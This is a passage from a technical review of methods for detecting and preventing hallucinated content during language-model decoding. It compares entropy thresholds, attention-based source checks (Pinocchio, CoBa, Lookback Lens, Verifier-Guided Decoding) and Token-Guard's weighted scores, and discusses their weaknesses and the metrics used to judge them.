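*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between entropy and hallucination in 2,000 answers based on retrieved documents. Still, 6% of the confident answers (entropy below 0.6) were not factually grounded, and 28% of the uncertain ones (entropy above 1.8) were not hallucinations. The researchers also inspected 100 high-entropy failures and traced 67 of them to retrieved passages that were related to the question but factually contradictory. Some of these answers may have agreed with a bad source rather than lacked support.

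A model may make a confident error because it never learned the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that this can't explain. They asked models trivia questions without any document and kept the questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. Then they changed the prompt and collected the new wrong answers. In one case, adding an instruction to be truthful changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer about the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

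With prompts written to resemble ordinary use, models made 9% to 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Certainty counted as high if it was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemma-2-27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on average but much worse on the high-certainty errors.

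These are tests of recall, so the percentages don't apply to summaries. But a summarizer can be confidently wrong for a similar reason. The trials described earlier suggested that BART had learned to put "Antonio" before "Conte" whoever the article was about. If so, it would probably write "Antonio" with low entropy even when the article was about another Conte, and the wrong name would pass Pinocchio's first check.

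### Several good wordings

Confidence can also be low when nothing is wrong. Suppose the summary has reached "signed a two-year" and the model gives "contract" a probability of 0.4, "deal" 0.35, "agreement" 0.15 and "pact" 0.1. The entropy is about 1.25, slightly higher than in the second row of the table. The article says that Graham signed a two-year contract, so all four words are fine, but the entropy check doesn't distinguish them from four guesses at his position.

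In Pinocchio, "contract" fails the entropy check but can pass another test because the word is in the article. The simpler version of CoBa has only the probability threshold. If six verbs fit a sentence equally well, each has a probability of at most 0.17, so this version rejects all six and backtracks unnecessarily.

Semantic entropy is designed for this problem. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes how it samples several completions, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the completions are spread across the groups. "Contract", "deal", "agreement" and "pact" would fall into one group, giving an entropy of zero, while "midfielder" and "striker" would be in separate groups. However, a decoder would have to generate several completions every time it tested a token, which takes a lot of compute.

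Semantic entropy does not reliably remove confident errors. With the base version of Mistral, Simhi and colleagues classed 39.6% of the errors on one dataset as highly certain using token probability, and 20.0% using semantic entropy. With the version trained to follow instructions, the figures were 28.7% and 31.2%, so semantic entropy gave no improvement.

### Confidence after post-training

Liu and colleagues chose token probability for CoBa based on earlier evidence that language models are well calibrated. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. This is roughly true of base models, which have only learned to predict text, but post-training them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer makes their calibration worse.

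Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, before and after post-training. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Post-training raised this error by 13.1 percentage points on average, and putting the question in chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy improved by 3.7 and 1.1 points, respectively. The error rose from 6% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 6% to 42% for Gemma 3 4B.

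*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes this partly to the fact that training aims at accuracy and few evaluations check calibration. It also points to the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues criticized for rewarding guesses.

The fall in entropy is the most direct problem for a decoder with a fixed threshold. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) found in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that post-training lowered the entropy of answers in all three model families tested, often without making the answers more accurate. On MMLU, Mistral-7B's average entropy fell from 0.680 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its accuracy barely changed, from 59.6% to 59.7%. In the units used above, entropy fell from about 0.94 to 0.45, crossing a threshold of 0.75, so answers that used to fail would now pass even though they are no more accurate. The comparison is loose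 because this entropy covers four answer options and Pinocchio's covers the whole vocabulary.

Hallucinations also become more confident after instruction tuning. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that about 20% of Mistral's hallucinations in one test had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of 0.9 or more. A higher confidence threshold would catch more hallucinations, but it would also flag more correct answers that have low certainty.

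Thresholds need resetting for each model. CoBa uses different values for Flan-T5 and LLaMA, and King and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments the settings they had chosen for BART did not work without changes for PEGASUS, another summarizer.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would not solve the problem, because calibration is about how often guesses are right. Suppose that 70% of the players in articles like the one about Graham are midfielders. A calibrated model would then give "midfielder" a probability of 0.7 when an article doesn't mention the player's position. The guess would be right seven times out of ten, even though the articles never support it.

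A program can test whether the source had any influence by running the model with and without the source. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) does this for finished answers. It runs an open model on each answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without, and a classifier measures how much the model's internal representation of each token changes. On two benchmarks and with three models, CORTEX found hallucinated tokens more accurately than a method that uses only each token's probability. Some of this advantage may come from training the classifier on labeled hallucinations, but the classifier also has information about the documents' effect that a single probability does not contain.

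## Attention and similarity to the source as signs of support

CORTEX has to run a model twice to tell whether the source influenced a token. Pinocchio uses less compute by looking for evidence in a single run. Four of its eight tests find the parts of the source that the model is attending to and check whether the candidate token, or a similar word, appears there.

### Pinocchio's four source checks

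Pinocchio uses BART's cross-attention, which is the attention from the summary to the source, only from the final layer. For each position in the source, King and colleagues take the highest weight from any head in that layer, then keep the five positions with the highest values. A "piece" of the source is a window of ten word pieces around one of these positions. Pinocchio reduces words to their dictionary forms before comparing them, so "signs" matches "signed".

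A token passes if it meets any one of these conditions:

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Top piece | The piece with the most attention contains the token. |
| Three of five | Three of the five pieces contain the token. |
| Attention share | The pieces that contain the token hold more than a third of the five pieces' total attention. |
| Similarity | The token's embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.15 to that of some word in the five pieces, and the token is neither capitalized nor a number word. |

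An embedding is the vector that represents a word inside a model. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u · v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The three matching checks overlap, but each accepts some tokens that the others reject. Suppose the five pieces have attention scores of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. A word that occurs only in the strongest piece passes the top-piece check, although 0.30 is less than a third of the total. A word that occurs only in the pieces with 0.25 and 0.15 passes on attention share alone, with a total of 0.40. The three-of-five check matters when one piece dominates. If one piece scores 0.60 and the other four score 0.10 each, a word in three of the weaker pieces has only 0.30 of the attention but still passes.

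King and colleagues don't say whether the windows can overlap. If windows can overlap and the model is attending to several neighboring words, one mention of "Graham" could fall into three windows and pass the three-of-five check by itself.

BART computes its attention before it chooses the next token, so the five pieces are the same for every candidate that extends a given partial text. Attention therefore can't separate "Graham" from "Brian". It only selects the pieces that Pinocchio compares with each candidate. "Graham" is in the article and passes if the model is attending to that part of it. "Brian" isn't in the article, and the similarity check doesn't apply to capitalized words, so it can't pass that way. This exception is sensible because the embeddings of first names tend to resemble one another, as do those of "two" and "three", and the check would otherwise approve a wrong name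 or number because the source contained a different one.

The exception can also count against a supported word. The article calls Graham's old club "Hibs", which supports "Hibernian", but "Hibernian" is spelled differently and has a capital letter, so it fails all four source checks and has to pass one of the other tests.

Lowercase guesses such as "midfielder" are the bigger problem. The article mentions a league match and ends with a link to the latest football transfers. The similarity threshold is only 0.15, so "midfielder" may well pass if the model is attending to "league" or "football". King and colleagues turned the similarity check off for the scientific descriptions in SCD, to make the output more extractive, but kept it for XSum. They don't report how many guesses passed the check.

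A false statement can also contain words that match the source. "Graham has joined Dundee United" uses only words that are in the article or very close to ones that are, but Dundee United is one of his former clubs. King and colleagues examined 20 inconsistent descriptions that Pinocchio had written for SCD. About a fifth of them paraphrased the source wrongly or changed its meaning by leaving something out, such as turning a long history of use into "the model of choice". Another fifth treated two different things as the same. Checking tokens one at a time is unlikely to catch either kind of error.

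### CoBa's distance to the nearest source word

The version of CoBa that its authors call CoBa-d compares each token with the whole document and ignores attention. For a candidate token v and a document C, Liu and colleagues compute

d(v, C) = min [1 − cos(Emb(v), Emb(c))],

where the minimum runs over all tokens c in the document and Emb gives a token's embedding. CoBa-d rejects v if this distance is above a threshold φ, which is 0.5 for Flan-T5 and 0.9 for LLaMA. The nearest word in the document therefore needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 or 0.1. These values aren't directly comparable with each other or with Pinocchio's 0.15, because each model arranges its embeddings differently. A token that occurs in the document has a distance of zero and always passes.

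Liu and colleagues tested this measure on the same annotated summaries they used to test their probability threshold. On average, the first token of a hallucination was farther from the document than the tokens before and after it.

One of their examples comes from an article about Neal Bishop, a Scunthorpe midfielder who had signed a one-year contract extension. With greedy decoding, Flan-T5 called the club "Scunthorpe United", which is its name, but the article never used the word "United". CoBa-d removed the word and produced "Scunthorpe have signed midfielder Neal Bishop on a one-year contract extension." Flan-T5 probably gave "United" a high probability after "Scunthorpe", so a confidence check would probably have missed the addition. Removing it was correct by the definition of consistency used here, but the reader gains little, and the new sentence sounds slightly as if Bishop had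 just joined the club.

The check would have kept "United" if the article had mentioned any other club with that word in its name. The article about Graham mentions Dundee United, so "Hibernian United" would pass there. Pinocchio's matching checks are stricter in this respect because they would accept "United" only if the model were attending to the words around "Dundee United".

With Flan-T5 on news articles, adding the distance check at φ = 0.5 raised AlignScore, an automatic measure of consistency, from 0.821 to 0.865. Tightening φ to 0.1 raised it only to 0.867. At 0.1, nearly every token has to be in the document, so the model can do little rewording. AlignScore compares the summary with the source, so it probably doesn't penalize copying, and a summary that copies more can score just as well while being less useful.

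### Attending to a passage and misstating it

Using attention to choose pieces of the source makes sense only if the model attends to whatever determines its next word. Researchers have argued about whether models do so since at least 2019. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reports a test on modified data in which the researchers knew which words went with the right answer. In most training runs, attention to those words stood out, at best, only from attention to nearby words, and larger variations across the rest of the text obscured the difference.

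*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) is more encouraging. Its method measures influence by deleting random parts of the input and recording the effect on the output. Averaging attention over all heads and layers was quite an inaccurate way to attribute text to its source. But with a separate learned coefficient for each head, attention became about as reliable as methods that repeat the deletions for every new example. So attention contains the information needed for attribution, but some heads are much more informative than others. Pinocchio takes the maximum over the heads of the final layer without testing which of them are informative.

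A model can attend to the right place and still get the content wrong. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave 15 models a memory test in which they read a series of letters and reported whether each one matched the letter N places earlier. When the models missed a true match, the attention heads that mattered most for the task were attending elsewhere in only 7% to 16% of cases, depending on N. In 41% to 57%, the heads were attending to the right letter, but their output already pointed to the wrong answer. In the remaining 27% to 43%, the heads' output pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it.

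When Gong also tried to repair the errors, sharpening the heads' attention barely helped, but partly erasing the identity of the competing letters helped a lot. The equivalent error in a summary would be to attend to "two-year contract" but write "until the end of the season" because other material in the text interfered. The test is artificial, though, and attention does reveal some errors. In false alarms, where a matching letter in the wrong position misled the models, their attention was off target in more than 90% of cases.

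Models that answer questions about sound and images also make mistakes while attending to the right evidence. In *TRACE* (2026), five audio models relied on the sound that the question was about in 66.6% to 72.5% of their wrong answers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the deeper layers of vision-language models attend to the part of the image that contains the answer, even when the models answer wrongly.

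A hallucinated word can also come with strong attention to something irrelevant. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, had the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs. In layers 20 to 27, where words for objects attend most strongly to the image, real and hallucinated objects received about the same amount of attention. The researchers then masked the areas the model had attended to and generated the description again. This removed about two thirds of the hallucinated objects, which suggests that something in the image, often a blurry patch, had prompted them. The other third stayed in the description, and the attention moved elsewhere. A typical example is a microwave in a kitchen without one. The model still has to attend to something, but it is writing what usually comes next, as BART does when it gives every footballer a position.

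### Lookback Lens

Pinocchio's source checks also depend on BART's separate encoder and decoder. Most recent chat models are decoder-only and keep the source and the answer in one sequence, so they have no separate cross-attention for these checks to use. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) notes that such a model has no explicit record of where each token came from and relies on attention to find the relevant tokens.

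However, a decoder-only model provides a signal that BART's cross-attention lacks. It divides its attention between the source and the words it has already written, and the share that goes to the source changes from token to token. In BART, the cross-attention weights over the source always add up to one, so they show where the model is attending but not how heavily it relies on the source.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a hallucination detector from this split. For each head, they compute the average weight on a token of the context (the prompt and the source) and the average weight on a token of the new text. The lookback ratio is

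LR = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new)).

Suppose the context has 1,000 tokens and the model has written 20. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the context, the average attention per token is 0.0008 for the context and 0.01 for the model's own text, and the ratio is about 0.07. If it gives 95%, the ratio is about 0.28. The ratio depends on both lengths as well as on the head, so no single cutoff would suit every case.

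Chuang and colleagues therefore train a classifier on the ratios from all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. They average each head's ratio over a span of text. A logistic regression then multiplies each average by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability that the span is supported. GPT-4o provided the training labels by marking the hallucinated passages in LLaMA's summaries of 1,000 news articles and its answers to 2,655 questions. On 70 summaries, GPT-4o's judgments agreed with human ones 97% of the time.

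When GPT-4o's marks set the span boundaries, a detector trained on question answering reached an AUROC of 0.85 on summaries, and one trained on summaries reached 0.82 on question answering. A decoder doesn't have those marks, and with fixed windows of eight tokens, both figures fell to 0.66. Classifiers that used the model's hidden states (its internal vectors) scored only 0.56 to 0.59 with the same windows.

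In heads with positive learned weights, more attention to the context goes with fewer hallucinations, but in heads with negative weights, text is more likely to be supported when the head attends to what the model has already written. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the heads with negative weights may keep the output consistent with itself. When they trained on question answering and tested on summaries, the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign gave an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the 100 most positive heads and 0.74 for the 100 most negative. A rule that treats more attention to the source as a sign of support in every head would discard about half of this evidence.

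It is less clear how many heads a detector needs. Chuang and colleagues found that their detector lost accuracy when they kept only ten heads, and concluded that the signal is spread across many heads. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) reports that a small subset of heads carries most of the signal in Llama-3.1-70B and three other models. Both findings may be right, because the two studies used different models and applied the ratio differently.

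The detector can't choose between individual tokens during decoding, because all candidates at a given step share the same attention. Chuang and colleagues instead sample eight continuations of eight tokens each, keep the one with the best detector score, and repeat. On XSum, this raised the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct from 49.0% to 58.6%, even though the detector was trained on CNN/Daily Mail. Unlike Pinocchio, this decoder can't reject all its candidates, so if all eight continuations contain a hallucination, it still writes the one with the best score.

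Reading attention weights used to take a lot of computing resources, because fast implementations avoid storing them. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) compute the summaries that five detectors need, including Lookback Lens, without storing the full set of weights. For Qwen3-8B, this increased the time to read a text by 16% at about 2,000 tokens and by 1.4% at 35,000. In their tests, adding attention to detectors that already use other internal signals significantly improved detection in 6 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and never significantly reduced it. Their software works on completed answers, so it would have to be adapted for a decoder that checks each word as the model writes it.

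### Checking each object in an image caption

*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) introduces Verifier-Guided Decoding, which combines learned attention features with backtracking. The method is designed for image captions, where the source is a picture and the typical hallucination is an object that isn't in it. It leaves the captioning model unchanged and adds a small classifier, the verifier, which scores each object as soon as the model has written the object's name.

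For each head, the verifier measures the total attention from the object's name to the image and the attention from the name to the first token of the sequence. Researchers call this first token the sink, and many heads put their weight on it when nothing else is relevant. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, which gives 2,048 numbers. The verifier adds three measures of confidence: entropy, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and the log probability of the chosen token. If a name has several tokens, the verifier averages the attention measurements over them.

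It then computes a risk score

r = σ(w · φ + b),

where φ is the list of 2,051 numbers, w holds their learned weights, b is a constant and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. Training penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. This is the sparse logistic readout.

The decoder works in five steps:

1. The model writes greedily until a noun recognizer finds a complete object name.
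2. The verifier computes r. If r is no higher than a threshold τ, the model continues.
3. If r is above τ, the decoder removes the name and restores the model's stored computations to the point just before it.
4. The decoder blocks the object's name and its synonyms.
5. The model continues greedily from that point, rewriting the rest of the caption.

The number of times the decoder can backtrack is limited to 40 per caption. Everything before the removed name stays as it was.

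### Why the signs matter

Yang and colleagues compared several signals by how well they separated real objects from hallucinated ones in LLaVA's captions:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sink attention, averaged over all heads | 0.504 |
| The three confidence measures together | 0.704 |
| Image attention, averaged over all heads | 0.811 |
| Best single head | 0.826 |
| Best single layer | 0.897 |
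| Signed pattern across all heads | 0.935 |

Sink attention averaged across heads detects hallucination no better than guessing. When the model hallucinates, sink attention rises in 455 heads and falls in 569, so the changes cancel out. A classifier that gives each head its own positive or negative weight can use both the increases and the decreases.

To find out what causes these changes, Yang and colleagues masked 180 real objects and compared the effect with masking an equally large area elsewhere in the same image, keeping the caption fixed. In one head, masking the object reduced attention to the image from 0.264 to 0.206 and raised sink attention from 0.488 to 0.534. In another, image attention didn't change, but sink attention fell by 0.127 and attention to the object's name and the recent text rose. Yang and colleagues interpret the first head as one that locates the object and shifts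 attention to the sink when the object is missing, and the second as one that continues the sentence from its wording. Both heads were hand-picked, but the effect in each kept the expected direction in four of five repeated fits.

The AUROC of 0.811 for average image attention seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding of no systematic difference between real and hallucinated objects in the same model. However, Wang and colleagues looked only at layers 20 to 27, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged over all layers. Yang and colleagues accept that the strongest points of attention can look alike, but argue that the total still falls.

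Some of the verifier's success comes from the type of object and its position in the caption, which alone give an AUROC of 0.794. When Yang and colleagues compared only objects of the same type at similar positions, the signed pattern scored 0.882. That is probably a better estimate of how much attention itself contributes, and still well above the score for confidence. The full pattern also worked in other models, with AUROCs between 0.927 and 0.939 across six configurations, although each configuration needed its own verifier.

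### Hallucinations removed and objects lost

For decoding, Yang and colleagues set τ so that the verifier accepted 90% of the real objects in a separate set of images, or 70% in a stricter setting. On the AMBER benchmark, they measured the hallucination score (the percentage of mentioned objects that aren't in the image) and object coverage (the percentage of real objects that the captions mention).

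| Model | Decoding | Hallucination score | Object coverage | Captions with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Greedy | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Confidence only, 90% setting | 8.5 | 51.3 | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Full verifier, 90% setting | 4.4 | 50.8 | 19.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Full verifier, 70% setting | 2.8 | 38.2 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Greedy | 7.4 | 68.4 | 44.3% |
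| Qwen2-VL-7B | Full verifier, 90% setting | 1.9 | 55.6 | 10.2% |
| Shikra-7B | Greedy | 11.4 | 51.1 | 47.9% |
| Shikra-7B | Full verifier, 90% setting | 4.3 | 47.4 | 17.6% |

When only the confidence measures triggered backtracking, the hallucination score got worse, although slightly fewer captions contained a hallucination. A false alarm removes a real object from the caption, and the model may replace it with one that isn't in the image. Even a correct alarm helps only if the new text is better. So backtracking is useful only if the check that triggers it is accurate enough.

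The full verifier did much better on LLaVA, with almost no loss of object coverage. Qwen2-VL's hallucination score fell by about three quarters, but its object coverage also fell by almost 13 points at the same setting.

Yang and colleagues also used the LLaVA verifier, without retraining it, on 4,500 images from another dataset, NoCaps. The share of captions that mentioned an object known to be absent fell from 8.90% to 7.89%. This is a relative reduction of 11%, compared with 44% for the hallucination score on AMBER. The captions were much shorter, at about 12 words, and 85% of them never triggered backtracking. None was empty, and only 13 reached the limit of 40.

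In a timing test, Verifier-Guided Decoding took 2.73 seconds per caption, 1.61 times as long as the 1.69 seconds for greedy decoding. Lookback Lens generates eight continuations for every one it keeps, whereas Verifier-Guided Decoding starts again only after its verifier flags an object.

The verifier needs labeled examples, which are easy to get for captions. Yang and colleagues used about 4,000 object mentions from LLaVA's captions, and a program labeled each one by checking it against the list of objects known to be in the image. Documents don't come with a list of everything they support, so Chuang and colleagues needed GPT-4o to mark hallucinations. Blocking a word and its synonyms may also work less well in a summary than in a caption. If the decoder blocks "midfielder" in the summary about Graham, the model can write "striker", which isn't a synonym and has just as little support.

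## Word frequency, and how the checks are combined

Six of Pinocchio's eight checks use BART's confidence or its attention to the source. The other two accept a token because it is common or easy to predict, whatever the article contains.

### The common-word checks

The stopword check accepts every stopword. The other check accepts a token that matches any of the top five guesses from RoBERTa, a separate language model that Facebook trained to fill in missing words.

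King and colleagues expect common words to be hallucinations less often than other words. This is reasonable for most function words. A summary needs "the" and "of" whatever the article is about, and few facts depend on them. A reworded sentence may also need a function word that doesn't appear in the part of the article the model is attending to, and that is a poor reason to reject the sentence.

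Some stopwords can reverse a meaning, though. The article about Graham says he played for six other Scottish clubs, including Dundee United, before joining Hibs. "Graham joined Dundee United after Hibs" gets the order wrong, and "after" is on the usual lists of stopwords, as are "before" and "not". The article also says Graham will be available on Saturday if he gets international clearance, but the check would let the model write that he will not be available.

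spaCy's stopword list includes number words such as "two" and "three". King and colleagues don't say which list they used. If it was spaCy's, the stopword check would accept a wrong number that the similarity check is designed to exclude.

Stopwords also help form hallucinated phrases. In BART's "on loan until the end of the season", five of the eight words are stopwords. King and colleagues switched the check off for XSum, partly to keep stopwords out of hallucinations, but left it on for SCD. With the check off, a stopword such as "the" can still pass if it appears in the attended part of the article or among RoBERTa's predictions.

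The RoBERTa check is harder to defend. King and colleagues don't say what text they give RoBERTa. If it gets only the summary so far, its predictions show what usually comes next in sentences like this one, with no information about the article. Football has few common positions, so "midfielder", "striker" and "defender" could easily all be in the top five. The check would then accept the positions BART guesses when the article doesn't mention one.

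Even so, Pinocchio's summaries rely less on stock phrases than BART's do. In the comparison of two- and three-word phrases described earlier, the slope of the line for Pinocchio's summaries didn't differ significantly from the slope for the human ones. The eight checks together therefore seem to remove some formulaic wording, although two of them favor it. King and colleagues report no results with individual checks removed, so it is unclear how many guesses pass because of RoBERTa.

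### One pass out of eight

Pinocchio uses an "or" rule, accepting a token if it passes any one of the eight checks. Different kinds of words can therefore pass for different reasons. "Of" can pass because it is common, and "Graham" because it is in the article. An "and" rule, which accepts a token only if it passes every check, would be useless here because the stopword check would exclude every word except stopwords.

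The "or" rule rarely rejects a supported token, but it accepts many unsupported ones. As an invented example, suppose that each of the eight checks passes 40% of supported tokens and 10% of unsupported ones, independently of the others. If p is the pass rate of a single check, a token passes at least one of the eight with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. The table also shows what would happen if Pinocchio required more than one pass.

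| Passes required | Supported tokens rejected | Unsupported tokens accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 ("or") | 1.7% | 57% |
| 2 of 8 | 11% | 19% |
| 3 of 8 | 32% | 3.8% |
| 8 of 8 ("and") | 99.9% | almost none |

The "or" rule accepts more than half of all unsupported tokens, but it rarely rejects supported ones, which matters because false rejections add up over a whole summary. With 20 supported tokens, the rule accepts all of them 71% of the time. If it required two passes, it would accept them all only 11% of the time, and in the remaining cases the search would have to change wording that was fine.

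The false acceptances add up too, because the search tests several candidates at each step. If BART generates four positions and the article supports none of them, all four must fail before the search stops trying to name a position. If each has a 43% chance of failing, all four fail about 3% of the time.

Real checks are not independent. The three that look for the token in the source all use the same five pieces of text, so they often give the same result. If all eight checks always gave the same result, every rule would reject 60% of supported tokens and accept 10% of unsupported ones, however many passes it required. The true figures for Pinocchio are probably between these and those in the first row of the table.

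One bad check can let many more unsupported tokens through under an "or" rule. If the RoBERTa check passed half of the unsupported tokens instead of a tenth, the rule would accept 76% of them instead of 57%, even with the other seven checks unchanged.

### Setting the thresholds by hand

The checks have many settings, such as the entropy threshold, the similarity threshold of 0.15, and the number and length of the pieces of source text. King and colleagues chose them by looking at around 20 samples from each dataset. This takes little work and needs no training or labels. It also makes the decoder easy to inspect, since a developer can see which check let a wrong word through.

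Twenty summaries are enough to notice a common fault but not a rare one. A fault that affects one summary in ten has a 12% chance of appearing in none of them.

The settings also differ between XSum and SCD, and those for BART didn't carry over to PEGASUS. King and colleagues give no figures for that failure and don't say which checks were responsible. Plausible reasons are that another summarizer can be more or less confident in general, spread its attention differently across its heads, or have embeddings with different typical similarities. Any of these would change how many tokens pass at a fixed threshold. King and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristics need to be adapted to each dataset and tested on more datasets.

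### Weighted scores in Token-Guard

A weighted score can take account of how strong each signal is, while a pass-or-fail check discards this information. Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, use such scores at two levels, for single tokens and for segments of text. At each step, their decoder takes several candidate tokens and gives each candidate the score

F(a) = 0.6 · cos(h, h̄) + 0.4 · P(a).

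P(a) is the model's probability for the token, h is the token's hidden state in the next-to-last layer, and h̄ is the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far. A token needs a score of at least 0.4.

In a weighted sum, a high value in one part can make up for a low value in the other. A token with a cosine similarity of 0.7 passes no matter how improbable it is, because the similarity alone contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A token with a probability of 1 passes even if its similarity is zero.

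The bigger problem is that h̄ describes the model's own output. The formula compares only the first token directly with the input, because no output exists yet. After "Cheltenham Town have signed Hibernian", the score for "midfielder" depends on how probable the word is and how well it fits the sentence so far, and it fits very well. The hidden states contain information about the source, since the model has read it, but the formula doesn't separate that information from everything else they contain.

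Consecutive accepted tokens form a segment, which gets a score of its own:

S = 0.5 · T + 0.3 · C + 0.2 · A.

T is a weighted average of the token scores. C measures how smoothly the hidden states change from one token to the next. A is the cosine similarity between the segment's average hidden state and that of the input. What happens next depends on S:

- At 0.75 or above, the decoder keeps the segment.
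- Between 0.55 and 0.75, it tries to repair the segment. The model rewrites the lowest-scoring token and its two neighbors, and the decoder computes S again, up to three times. If S stays below 0.75, the decoder discards the segment.
- Below 0.55, it discards the segment immediately.

The decoder then joins the surviving segments into an answer and scores the answer as a whole. If this score is too low, the decoder tries again or returns "cannot answer".

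Suppose a segment has T = 0.7, C = 0.8 and A = 0.6. Then S is 0.71, and the decoder attempts a repair. If the new wording raises T to 0.8, S becomes 0.76 and the segment passes, although it is no closer to the input than before. A, which compares the segment directly with the input, has a weight of only 0.2, so a segment with perfect T and C would pass even if A were zero.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that checking tokens in this way reduces hallucination. The proof is for a decoder that treats a high score as a sign that a token is probably wrong and lowers that token's probability. Their own decoder keeps high-scoring tokens, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

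### What the F1 scores measure

With Llama-3.1-8B, Token-Guard raised the average F1 score across seven sets of questions from 28.29 to 51.03. With Qwen3-8B, it rose from 44.25 to 53.98. Zhu and colleagues also removed one component at a time and tested the result on two of the sets, where the unmodified Llama model averages 29.46:

| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Full Token-Guard | 56.23 |
| Without scoring the whole answer | 52.05 |
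| Without segment scores | 49.65 |
| Without the special prompts | 43.87 |
| Without token scores | 37.31 |

The token scores matter most, followed by the prompts, which direct the model to rely on the input. For some datasets, the prompts also specify the form of the answer, such as starting with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". An ordinary decoder could use the same prompts, so not all of the improvement comes from checking tokens.

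F1 here measures word overlap with a reference answer. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers, and Zhu and colleagues multiply it by 100. If the reference is "Graham signed a two-year contract", the answer "Graham signed a three-year contract" shares four of its five words and scores 80, although it gets the contract's length wrong. The answer "A deal lasting two years" is correct but scores 20.

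Answer length also affects F1. If the reference is "two years", a correct ten-word sentence that contains both words scores only 33. A decoder can therefore raise F1 by making answers shorter or closer to the expected format, without removing any unsupported content.

F1 can penalize answers that the source supports, as two published error cases show. In one, the question asked for a genus of moth, and Token-Guard correctly answered "Indogrammodes", which was in the passage. The answer scored zero because the reference gave the family, "Crambidae". In the other, Token-Guard named the right two types of virus sample but lost points for leaving out the patient numbers. The rise in F1 shows that the answers became more like the references, which probably includes some reduction in hallucination, but we can't tell how much from F1.

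The comparison with other methods is also closer than the main results suggest. Self-RAG, which retrieves evidence and critiques its own answers, averaged 51.78, slightly above Token-Guard. Self-RAG did better on three of the seven sets and Token-Guard on the other four, including both that require reasoning over a passage.

Zhu and colleagues chose their weights and limits with a grid search, which tries many combinations and compares the results. They say the search used the benchmarks' training data, but the chosen combination has exactly the same F1 (51.03) and time per answer (113.29 seconds) in the search as in the main results. This suggests that they tuned the decoder on the same questions they used to test it.

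Zhu and colleagues conclude that Token-Guard works across model sizes without further tuning, but their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model are mixed. On RAGTruth, Token-Guard scored 15.66 with this model, while asking the model to reason step by step scored 32.70. They attribute the low score to RAGTruth's long documents, which small models handle badly. Fixed thresholds may also have contributed, as they may have with PEGASUS.

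### Learning the combination from labels

If annotators mark which tokens are hallucinated, a program can learn how much weight each signal deserves. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, tested how much this helps. The detector uses 33 measurements per token. Twenty come from the text, such as whether the word appears in the source. Seven come from a model that judges whether the source entails or contradicts the sentence, and six from a small language model that measures how surprising the word is. On RAGTruth, the results were:

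| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether the word appears in the source | 0.597 |
| Best single measurement | 0.641 |
| Learned weighted sum of all 33 | 0.730 |
| Sequence model, reading forward only | 0.802 |
| Sequence model, reading in both directions | 0.840 |

No single measurement detects hallucinations well, and a weighted sum is clearly better than any of them. The largest improvement comes from considering neighboring tokens together. In RAGTruth, a token that follows a hallucinated one has a 90% chance of being hallucinated too, compared with 0.6% after a supported one. A detector that has found the start of a hallucination can use this to flag the rest, which confidence measures miss.

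A decoder can't achieve the best figure, because the model that reads in both directions uses tokens that don't exist yet during writing. Even 0.802 is optimistic, because the entailment measurements describe complete sentences, and a decoder couldn't use them until it finished the sentence.

The learned combination worked well on text from language models it hadn't seen in training, with an average AUROC of 0.808. That is better than Pinocchio's result with PEGASUS, perhaps because the measurements come from outside the model that writes the text and don't depend on how confident that model usually is. But when Itkin trained the detector on RAGTruth and tested it on another dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.634, so the learned weights still need to be adapted to new material.

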